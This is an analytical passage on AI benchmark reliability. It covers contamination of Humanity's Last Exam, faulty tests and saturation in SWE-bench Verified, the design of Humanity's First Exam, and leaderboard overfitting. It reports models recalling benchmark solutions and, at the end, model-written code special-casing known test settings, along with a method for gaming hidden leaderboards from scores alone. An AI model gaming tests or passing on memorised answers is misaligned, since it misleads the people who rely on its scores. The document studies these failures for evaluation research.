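The public questions and answers have been online since the launch, so any later model may have trained on them. The makers therefore list later models separately. Copies have also spread. For example, the Stanford AIMS Lab has published a response matrix for 1,792 of the questions, along with sample questions and several models' answers.

A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. As a precaution, the makers looked for questions that models answered correctly only with search, had people check them, and removed the ones that were easy to look up. Leading models' scores stayed about the same after the removal. This precaution deals with facts that were already on the web, but not with copies of the exam itself.

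A tester can block websites known to hold the questions, but a blocklist misses copies on other sites, and a very broad one also blocks sources that an honest researcher would use. It would be safer to search each run's logs for pages that contain the question's text and to discard the answers that followed. A score achieved with tools is hard to interpret unless the developer reports which sites it blocked and whether anyone read the logs.

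Land and Bikel became suspicious of one reward model because it agreed unusually often with wrong answer keys. The same kind of agreement offers some indirect evidence about whether models were trained on this exam's answers. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7.9% before the changes, but they were nearly level afterwards, at 50.2% and 47.5%. That pattern would fit a model that had learned some of the published answers. It would also fit one that was better at working out what a badly worded question meant, because some of these questions had faulty wording but a correct key. Scores on the questions where only the key changed would help distinguish these explanations.

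The private set could provide more direct evidence, and the makers created it partly for this purpose. But the leaderboard of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, ranks models on the public questions, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of public and private scores. With 500 private questions, a model that scores about 60% would be unlikely to show a gap of more than five points between the two sets by chance. The sets may differ in difficulty or in their share of wrong answer keys, so the fairest test would compare this gap across models. If most models lose two points on the private questions and one loses twelve, that model has probably learned some of the public ones.

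Independent testers have begun to move away from the original exam. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave held-out sets more weight in its overall index to prevent gaming. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists HLE as a legacy test and says the index uses a successor, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. The same page labels another test as private but does not label HLE-Diamond that way. The new set may well have fewer wrong answer keys, but if its questions are public, developers can train on them as easily as on the original exam's.

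## SWE-bench Verified: when the remaining items stop separating the leaders

Whereas Humanity's Last Exam kept a question only if models failed it, OpenAI chose the items of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test from August 2024, by asking programmers whether each one was fair. Even so, by 2026 many of the items that the best systems still failed were faulty, and the scores could no longer rank those systems.

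### An issue, a repository and hidden tests

Each item starts from a real issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after the change. The second passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent solves the item only if every test passes.

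The tests come from the project's history. Programmers wrote most of the first group to check one specific fix, so a different fix that also works may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the original SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of 2,294 items. A user of the scikit-learn library reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, an agent had to make the function show a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not read.

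To remove such items, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 items drawn at random. Three developers rated each item from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped an item if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the items and left about 540. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the items that would take a developer more than an hour and drew the rest at random.

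No model's results influenced which items were kept, so the selection could not penalize any model the way a panel's votes can. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible items and not just hard ones.

### Thirty submissions and no separable neighbours

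By early 2026 the best score had passed 80%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 134 submissions with public leaderboard results for every item. Each submission combines a model with a scaffold, the software that lets it search files, edit code and run commands. The top two submissions each solve 396 of the 500 items. The top ten all solve the same 285 and fail the same 51, so their results differ on only the other 164.

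Liu and colleagues compared neighbours in the ranking with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the items that one system solves and the other fails. Suppose systems X and Y take a test of 20 items, with these invented results:

| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Both solve | 10 |
| Both fail | 4 |
| Only X solves | 4 |
| Only Y solves | 2 |

X scores 70% and Y scores 60%. Only one of them solved each of six items, and X solved four of those. If the two are equally good, each of the six is like a fair coin toss. Six tosses split 4–2 or more unevenly 69% of the time, so X's lead is very weak evidence that X is better.

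If we drop the 14 items on which X and Y agree, X scores 67% and Y scores 33%, so the lead grows from 10 points to 33. But the evidence is still a 4–2 split on six items, and six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 69% of the time. The shared items show that the two systems are similar, but not which is better. To show a difference at the usual 5% threshold, X would have to win all six disputed items.

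The top two submissions on SWE-bench Verified disagree on 36 items, and each solves 18 that the other fails. In the top thirty, a typical pair of neighbours disagrees on 61 items, and their totals differ by one. For the difference to be statistically significant, one of them would have to solve about 39 of the 61, a lead of 3.4 percentage points. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs came close to a significant difference, and neither did systems up to five places apart.

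Liu and colleagues also rescored the top thirty systems on only the 209 items that some but not all of the top twenty solve. The gap between first and last widened from 8.8 points to 18.7, and three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but the test still separated none of them. Each deleted item had given all of the top twenty the same mark, so all three swaps must involve a system from outside the top twenty.

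The ranking does contain some information. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 pass the test, and 41 still pass after correcting for the number of comparisons. On the full SWE-bench of 2,294 items, where submissions range from 0.2% to 52.6%, the test separates 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend publishing tiers instead of ranks. They find two or three tiers in the top thirty, depending on the rule used.

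More items of the same kind would be a very expensive remedy. If b is the number of items that only the first system solves, and c the number that only the second solves, a lead becomes detectable at roughly

|b − c| ≥ 1.96 √(b + c)

If two systems disagree on 54 of 500 items and one leads by two, the test would need about 26,000 items for that lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level, assuming the disagreements and the lead grew in proportion to the number of items. If the disagreements split 60–40 instead, about 900 items would be enough.

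Choosing items by their overall discrimination would not help either. Liu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to all the submissions and found an average discrimination of 2.52 for the items that cannot separate the top ten, against 1.82 for those that can. The items that cannot separate the top ten have the higher average because they separate the systems of 2023 from those of 2025 very well.

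Even a clear lead would be partly due to the scaffold used with the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine different scaffolds and solves between 168 and 317 items. The analysis also has only one run per submission, so it doesn't account for chance variation between runs.

### What the unsolved items turned out to be

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 items:

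- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insist on a detail that the issue leaves open. One issue asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. In one case a programmer had fixed three bugs together. The item describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
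- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited items, which were ones a strong model struggled with. The 82 faulty items are 16.4% of the whole test, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 items outside that group. Filters that keep the items models fail tend to collect items with wrong answer keys. Progress had a similar effect here without any filter, because as systems learned to solve the sound items, the faulty ones became a growing share of those left unsolved.

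Liu and colleagues doubt that faults are the main reason the leaders fail the same items. Before any of these systems existed, OpenAI's reviewers estimated how long each fix would take. They put 33% of the 51 unsolved items at over an hour and only 14% at under 15 minutes, which looks like ordinary difficulty. But harder items are also more likely to have faulty tests. In November, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) flagged 13% of the items with the shortest estimates as having tests that demand too much, and 58% of those estimated at over an hour. Tests for bigger changes probably have more unstated details to check.

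Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue and its tests and judge whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged an item only if both models judged that some reasonable fixes would fail. On items that earlier evidence had classified, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. The top thirty submissions solve an average of 31% of the flagged items and 88% of the others. The flagged items include 85% of those that none of the thirty solves.

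A low pass rate doesn't prove that the failed solutions were right, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests to accept other reasonable fixes. The new tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the original fix and earlier successful solutions. The researchers then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed only the first group of tests, and 61% passed.

One issue asks pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to stop storing its data in one folder and use the folder a standard specifies instead. The original tests require a third location. All thirty submissions failed the original tests but passed the relaxed version.

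The 61% is an upper bound on the share of these solutions that should have passed, because weaker tests let more solutions through whether or not the originals were faulty. When the researchers forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. Some relaxed tests are also clearly too loose. The new pylint test, for example, would accept a folder that the issue gives no reason to use.

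If they all counted, each of the top thirty would gain between 33 and 60 items, and 28 of the thirty would change rank, by up to ten places.

| Submission | Solved | Rank | Solved with relaxed tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 1 (tied) | 437 | 3 |
| Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 1 (tied) | 434 | 4 |
| Trae with Doubao Seed Code | 394 | 3 | 439 | 1 |
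| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 | 6 (tied) | 438 | 2 |
| mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 | 359 | 23 (tied) | 419 | 14 (tied) |

The new order is not reliable either, because the first three submissions are within two items of each other, which is too close to rank them. When neighbours differ by about one item, almost any change to the grading will reshuffle them.

### Passing a test that demands too much

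An agent can pass a faulty item by guessing the unstated detail, working it out from the rest of the code, or remembering the original fix. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one item require a setting named edit_only, which the issue doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the setting was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

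OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each item for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some items. Gemini did this given only an item's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers, so its questions could have leaked them, although a second model checked the strongest cases for this. The examples prove that contamination exists, but don't show how many points it adds to a score.

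Liu and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing items from different years, expecting models to know older ones better, and detected no effect. This test is weak because every item was already public in 2023. They also cite a study in which models shown only the issue named the faulty file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified items, against 53% in unfamiliar projects.

Claude Mythos 5 reached 95.5% by June 2026, according to R&D World (2026), so it failed only about 22 items. Even if all of those were among the 82 faulty ones, it passed about 60 items that OpenAI's reviewers had called extremely difficult or impossible. Either the reviewers underestimated how much a good programmer can infer from the surrounding code, or the model had memorized solutions from its training data.

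Anthropic's analysis of its earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that memorization does not fully explain the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the items on which an automated check suspected any of the compared models of having memorized the fix. At the main threshold, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points and remained substantial. But the check looks for copied code and comments, so it could easily miss a model that had remembered only the name of a function.

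A few remembered names can change the ranking of the leaders. A typical top-thirty submission solves 31% of the 117 flagged items, or about 36, while only 43 items separate first place from thirtieth. A submission in 16th place would tie with the eighth by solving ten more items. It would get the same score whether it did so by writing better code or by remembering or luckily guessing ten details.

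The usual item statistics would not expose memorization, because an item that mostly strong models remember still appears to separate strong models from weak ones. Aggarwal and Hu propose giving models the issue, with and without access to the code, and asking them to supply the unstated details, then comparing the results for models from different dates. This would help distinguish memory from inference.

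OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open models. However, OpenAI's evidence pointed to contamination in its own model too, and Aggarwal and Hu found the same kind of fault with a different method. Ganhotra (2026) makes a fairer complaint in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each item, so outsiders cannot rescore models on the sound ones.

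### The case for keeping it

In an April 2026 Hacker News thread, Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, accepted that the test was saturated at 93.9% but argued that models below that level still had room to improve. Most systems score well below it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) found a median of 46.6% among the 133 entries on the leaderboard by September 2025. Another commenter reasonably argued that a model scoring 90% is surely better than one scoring 40%, but that the difference between 90% and 93% isn't enough to tell which model is better.

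Testers can also remove some ways of cheating. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs with no internet access, using a copy of each project from which Epoch has deleted all history after the issue, because an agent could find the fix in that history. These measures don't stop a model from recalling a fix it saw in training.

The archive of past results remains useful for research on testing itself. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, used the recorded steps of 107 systems to predict a new system's full score from very few items. With a single random item, adding the recorded steps to an IRT model cut the average error from 13 percentage points to 8. That is still far too imprecise to separate the leaders, but it could be enough to rule out a weak system with little testing.

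### What has replaced it

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public items cover four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's dashboard would switch to it too. The best score on the public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, starting before OpenAI's recommendation. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those items were broken. The faults were largely of the same kind as in SWE-bench Verified, which is not surprising, because both sets of items came from the history of existing projects.

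No single test has since replaced SWE-bench Verified. The contents page of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has no section on it. The page still lists SWE-Bench Pro, along with versions of SWE-bench for other languages and for images, and newer tests such as DeepSWE, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Developers also report results on their private tests, which Ganhotra objects to because nobody outside the companies can check them. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with the results of an audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, any checks for leaks and a second score on the cleaner items.

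Some new tests address one of the two main faults. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses an agent to write tests that adapt to each submitted solution, so a solution need not fail for using a different function name. However, the agent may accept a bad solution or test two systems unequally. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) addresses memorization by using code licensed from private companies. The best system on it, Claude Fable 5.1, solves 38.8%, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Repeated attempts make the score on those ten more precise, but they do not show whether a narrow lead would hold on ten different tasks.

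## Humanity's First Exam: easy questions chosen because some model failed

The coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam are hard for most people too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, tests how reliably models answer questions that people typically answer in about a minute. More than half of its 544 prompts include an image. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

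### From viral mistakes to 544 prompts

The project started with posts on X and Reddit in which people shared simple mistakes made by newly released models. These posts are an easy source of ideas but a poor guide to how often models fail, because people rarely share correct answers. Someone who asks 100 questions that a model answers correctly 99% of the time has a 63% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Later models may also have been trained on any question that spread widely.

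Kelly and colleagues therefore used the viral failures mainly to decide which skills to test. They gathered 500 examples from social media, public lists of failures and elementary-level exams, and sorted them into 23 skills, such as counting objects. They then wrote new questions in five steps:

1. **Seeds.** They ran each new question, called a seed, four times on each of five models: two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They kept it if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that it needed no special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.
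2. **Variants.** They wrote four similar questions for each seed and ran them on the same five models plus Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Each variant needed at least one wrong answer in 28.
3. **Human solvers.** Four people tried each seed without calculators or other tools. A family (a seed with its variants) stayed if at least three of them solved the seed.
4. **Audit.** Reviewers removed a family if its seed, or at least two of its variants, had a fault such as an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.
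5. **Trimming.** They dropped one variant from each family. If the audit had flagged a variant, they dropped that one, and otherwise they dropped a redundant one that models passed most often.

| Stage | Families | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that made a model fail | – | 321 |
| Seeds with four variants that also did | 315 | 1,575 |
| At least three of four people solved the seed | 251 | 1,255 |
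| After the audit | 136 | 680 |
| After trimming | 136 | 544 |

The audit removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human test, or 46%. The share of faulty prompts was probably much lower, because each family had five prompts and the reviewers also counted variants that changed the task. Still, a failure filter can require a lot of checking, even for simple questions. The human solvers could not have caught most of these faults, because they never saw the variants and a person can easily give the expected answer to a question that has a second defensible answer.

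### One failure in twenty attempts

Humanity's Last Exam kept an exact-answer question only if every screening model got it wrong, whereas Humanity's First Exam required only one wrong answer from its whole panel. If every model answers an item correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − p^20 for a seed (20 attempts) and 1 − p^28 for a variant (28 attempts).

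| Pass rate per attempt | Chance that a seed gets in | Chance that a variant gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 95% |
| 97% | 46% | 57% |
| 99% | 18% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 3% |

A seed that each of the five models passes 97% of the time therefore has a 46% chance of getting in. Requiring two wrong answers in 20 would have cut that chance to 12%, and requiring all five models to fail the seed on a single attempt would have cut it to about one in 41 million. Writers could also replace a variant that the models always passed, and at a 97% pass rate they would need fewer than two drafts on average to get one in.

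In practice, most of the questions were harder than that for the screening models. Kelly and colleagues ran five of the seven on the finished exam, and the models' single-attempt scores ranged from 60.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84.5% for GPT-5.5.

The lenient rule also has the advantage that the exam can include questions that strong models pass and weak ones fail, since one weak model's mistake is enough to keep a question. Filters that keep only questions that most of the panel fails tend to discard these.

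Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the exam measures reliability on questions chosen to expose blind spots, which are not a fair sample of everyday requests. They also note that 16 of the 18 models they ranked came out after they had finished collecting questions, and that models do about equally well on seeds and variants. The first point largely addresses the concern that a screening model's own votes lower its score, and none of the 18 was on the screening panel. However, all 18 come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the panel consisted entirely of earlier models from those companies, so the ranked models may share some of the weaknesses that the filter selected for. The second point is weaker because the variants went through the same kind of filter as the seeds.

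The exam's error rates therefore can't predict how often models fail at ordinary work. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, it would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps. But most steps in ordinary work, unlike the exam's questions, were not chosen because a model had failed them.

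### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

Kelly and colleagues ran each model six times on every prompt. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of attempts that are correct. The stricter pass^4 is the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all correct. If c of the six are correct, then

pass^4 = C(c,4) / C(6,4)

where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. Six correct attempts give 15/15 = 1, five give 5/15 = 0.33, and four give 1/15 = 0.07. Three or fewer give zero.

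Family pass^4 multiplies the pass^4 values of a family's four prompts, which gives the chance that sixteen attempts, four on each prompt, are all correct. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family has a pass@1 of 23/24, or 96%, but a family pass^4 of 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33%.

Small error rates compound over sixteen attempts. If errors were random, a model with 98% accuracy would get all sixteen right 72% of the time, and one with 96% accuracy only 52% of the time. The table compares this calculation with some actual results, each at the highest reasoning effort tested.

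| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 if errors were random | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

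The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single attempt and average 85.8% on the strict measure. Strict scores are higher than the calculation predicts because models tend to fail the same prompts repeatedly, so their errors fall in fewer families.

Scores are more spread out on family pass^4, the stricter measure, than on pass@1. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on pass@1 and by 11.9 points on family pass^4. Combining the two models' 95% intervals as if they were independent gives a margin of about 2.3 points on pass@1 and 7.7 on family pass^4. The lead is more than five times as large on family pass^4, but only about 1.6 times as large relative to the margin. That is enough to separate first place from fifth, which pass@1 barely fails to do.

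The exam does not separate close neighbors. Of the 17 neighboring pairs in the ranking of 18 models, only Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna differ by more than their margin, by the same rough calculation. Comparing the models family by family would be more sensitive, because they all answered the same questions.

The ranking also depends on the mix of skills. Gemini 4 Hydrogen beats GPT-6.1 Terra on mathematics and algorithms, 93.3% to 86.6%, and on reasoning and language, 83.7% to 74.2%. But it trails by 23.5 points on vision, the largest category, and finishes 7.5 points behind overall.

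Reasoning effort affects which questions separate the models. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its strict score on mathematics and algorithms from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Mathematics questions that separate models at low effort may therefore separate them much less at high effort, while vision questions may be less affected.

Google's Gemini generated the images in most of the prompts that have them, which could have favored Google's models. Kelly and colleagues reply that people were most accurate on the vision seeds and that models from other companies had the highest scores on prompts with images. These results make a large advantage unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

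### Inconsistent answers and consistent failures

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, lack of ability is rarely the reason. They base this on family pass@4, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts across a family is correct, which is 100% for the top eleven models.

But that measure sets a very low bar. A model that always solves three prompts in a family and never solves the fourth gets 100% on family pass@4 and zero on family pass^4, even though its answers are perfectly consistent. Kelly and colleagues report that, on average, about half of the shortfall on family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. On a given prompt, it has a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right. It is therefore very rarely inconsistent, and most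 of its lost points come from about eleven prompts that it almost always fails.

The four prompts in a family also differ more than the word "variant" suggests. In the neon sign family, one prompt asks for the color of every vowel in a phrase, and another asks for the color of the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Failing one prompt is only weakly linked to failing the others, whereas a model would usually fail all four together if they tested one ability that it either had or lacked. Gemini 4 Carbon's average pass^4 is 93.8%. If its results on the four prompts were unrelated, its family score would be 77.4%, which is close to its actual score of 80.5%.

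Different models often fail the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models fail the same variant. All 18 models combined get it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 on the other three variants. The variant passed the audit, so it may simply be harder, but a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern.

Such faults matter more on the strict measure. A wrong key on one prompt takes about 0.2 points off the highest possible pass@1, but 0.7 points off the highest possible family pass^4, because it spoils one family in 136. Random grading errors compound too. A grader that wrongly rejected 0.3% of correct answers would make a perfect model fail nearly 5% of families.

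Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer, and Kelly and colleagues accept that using one model could introduce errors or a bias toward Google. But they note that the answers are short and objective, and that a check by Claude Fable 5.2 found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong, or about 170, might be correct or defensible. Since each prompt has 108 attempts across the 18 models, one or two prompts with wrong answer keys could account for nearly all of these.

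This suggests that few faults remain, but the check covered only answers marked wrong, so it could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Claude Fable 5.2 also saw the reference answer and may misread the images. People could easily recheck the few prompts that nearly all the leading models fail.

### How easy the questions are for people

People answered the seeds in the final exam correctly 90.8% of the time, a lower rate than any of the twelve highest-ranked models achieved on the exam's prompts. Even that human figure is inflated, because the researchers used the same answers to decide which seeds to keep. Before that selection, it was 80.3%.

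A reviewer blamed 244 of the human solvers' 248 wrong answers on the person rather than the question, so most were slips on tasks that people can generally do. For example, three of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and did well at counting objects, which models often get wrong.

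No person took the variants or repeated a question, so there is no human score on the strict measure. If people made errors at random 9.2% of the time, they would get sixteen answers right in a row only 21% of the time. Their errors might cluster, as the models' do, which would raise that figure. Kelly and colleagues list this gap among the exam's limits. They also report that models fail seeds and variants at similar rates, and that the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 is almost unchanged in the 86 families whose seed all four people solved. This is good evidence that models also fail questions that don't confuse people, but it does not show that people would be more consistent than the best models.

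### Publishing the most discriminating fifth

Kelly and colleagues published 28 of the 136 families, each made up of a seed and its three variants. That came to 112 prompts, and they held out the other 432. To choose the families, they fitted the two-parameter model to 84,864 answers from 26 combinations of model and reasoning effort. They then grouped the 136 seeds by skill and by estimated difficulty, and took the most discriminating fifth of each group.

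The public set lets outsiders inspect the questions and test their own models cheaply. It ranks models in nearly the same order as the whole exam, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But the researchers measured this before the release, when developers could not yet train on the public prompts. The correlation may fall if some developers train on them and others don't.

Even before the release, 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds. The public families are part of the full exam, so the two scores are partly based on the same answers. The 18 ranked models also range from 18.6% to 92.4% on the strict measure, so 28 randomly chosen families would probably put most of them in the right order too. Kelly and colleagues do not report results for a random selection.

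This choice lets developers train on the seeds that best separated models. A random choice within each group would have left the private set about as informative per prompt as the full exam. The private set may have lost little information, though, because only the 28 seeds had to be discriminating. The other 84 public prompts came with them as variants, and because failures within a family are only weakly related, those variants may be no more discriminating than the private prompts. As with the safety items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated, some of the chosen seeds will probably separate new models less well than expected, which also weakens the case for choosing them.

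The public families still count toward the official score. According to Rojas, the strict score covers all 544 prompts, so a developer that trains on the public ones can directly affect about a fifth of it. It would be better to rank models on the private families alone and publish their scores on the public ones separately. Readers could then spot a model that did unusually well on the public families compared with its rivals.

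The 432 private prompts are also not fully secret, because the researchers had to send all of them to OpenAI and Anthropic to test those companies' closed models, and the companies could have logged them. Google wrote the prompts and also competes on the exam. It has not used its position to put its own models on top, since OpenAI's models hold first, second and fourth place, but an independent organization would be a better keeper of the private set.

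### A $50,000 contest for new failures

Kelly and colleagues expect the exam to need new questions regularly as models improve. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The contest runs until December 15 on Kaggle, the data-science site that hosts the exam. Rojas reports that the prizes are Kaggle merchandise worth $50,000.

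The $50,000 in prizes is a tenth of the $500,000 prize pool that Scale Labs lists for Humanity's Last Exam. If the contest produced another 544 usable prompts, it would pay about $92 per prompt, compared with $200 per public question for Humanity's Last Exam. A lower price makes sense because the writers need no expertise and can see at once whether a model has failed.

However, the prizes pay only for candidate questions. Screening the 315 families took at least 41,700 model answers, not counting answers to questions that failed the screening. The human solvers gave 1,260 answers at a median of 1.5 minutes each, which suggests roughly 32 hours of work. Auditing 1,255 prompts at ten minutes each would take more than 200 hours. As with the expert questions in the Arena-Hard cost example, checking the items probably costs more than finding ones that models fail.

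Contestants also have a reason to try many questions and submit any that a model gets wrong once. Google will need to run each submission many times, preferably on models that the contestant did not use, to distinguish a lasting weakness from an unlucky answer.

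## How much a developer can gain by optimising for known items

Google kept most of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam private so that other developers could not train on them. But anyone who can repeatedly submit systems to a private test learns something from every score. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) worked out how much a Kaggle contestant can gain from scores alone. Contestants saw the test questions but not the answers. They could submit many lists of predicted answers and see each list's score on a public leaderboard. Kaggle based the final ranking on a separate part of the test.

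### Scores alone can reveal a hidden test

On a test of yes-or-no questions, a contestant with no skill at all can climb the public leaderboard in three steps:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote among many of them is right more often still. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 random answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The public score rose well above 50%, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed at about 50%.

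The gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. The table gives approximate scores for the final list at three test lengths.

| Questions in the test | After 100 submissions | After 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 57% |

A smaller test is easier to overfit because luck affects its scores more. The score of a list of random answers has a standard deviation of 5 points on 100 questions but 0.5 points on 10,000, so a developer learns more about each answer from a good score on the short test. For the same gain, a developer would need about 140 times as many submissions on a test as long as MMLU as on a 100-item set.

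Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this if contestants submit programs instead of lists of answers. A program can give each question an arbitrary but fixed answer based on its wording, and a later program can take the majority vote. Few developers would do this on purpose. Most choose the best of several variants, and the luck in the winning score grows much more slowly, roughly with √(log k / n). Blum and Hardt proved that no way of reporting scores can guarantee an error smaller than that order, even if the contestant fixes all the variants in advance.

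Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so most random lists reveal almost nothing. Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that a contestant can get around it by opening a new account for every submission, and that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about a million test items. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack, which builds on whichever change last raised the published score.

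Real contestants may overfit much less. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, where 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, about nine per team, on 3,600 public items. With so few attempts, even the random-answer attack would gain only about one point on yes-or-no questions. People who use a leaderboard only to check for clear improvements are also, in effect, following the Ladder's rule voluntarily.

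### Programs that recognise the test

Automated search can use feedback much more thoroughly than a person can. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write graphics chip programs for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. Each search lasted 10 to 15 rounds and kept a new version only if it scored better on a few known settings, such as particular problem sizes. Gallego then tested the final program on a setting not used in the search.

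In 53 of the 65 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the known settings. In 16 of those 53, the improvement did not carry over to a new setting. In two of the 16, this was because the chip was already running at its limit in the new setting, which leaves 14 of 53, or 26%, that the limit does not explain. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the test. On one task, Opus 4.7 had written a fast path for a value that all the known settings shared. Its program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on those settings but 10% slower on the new one.

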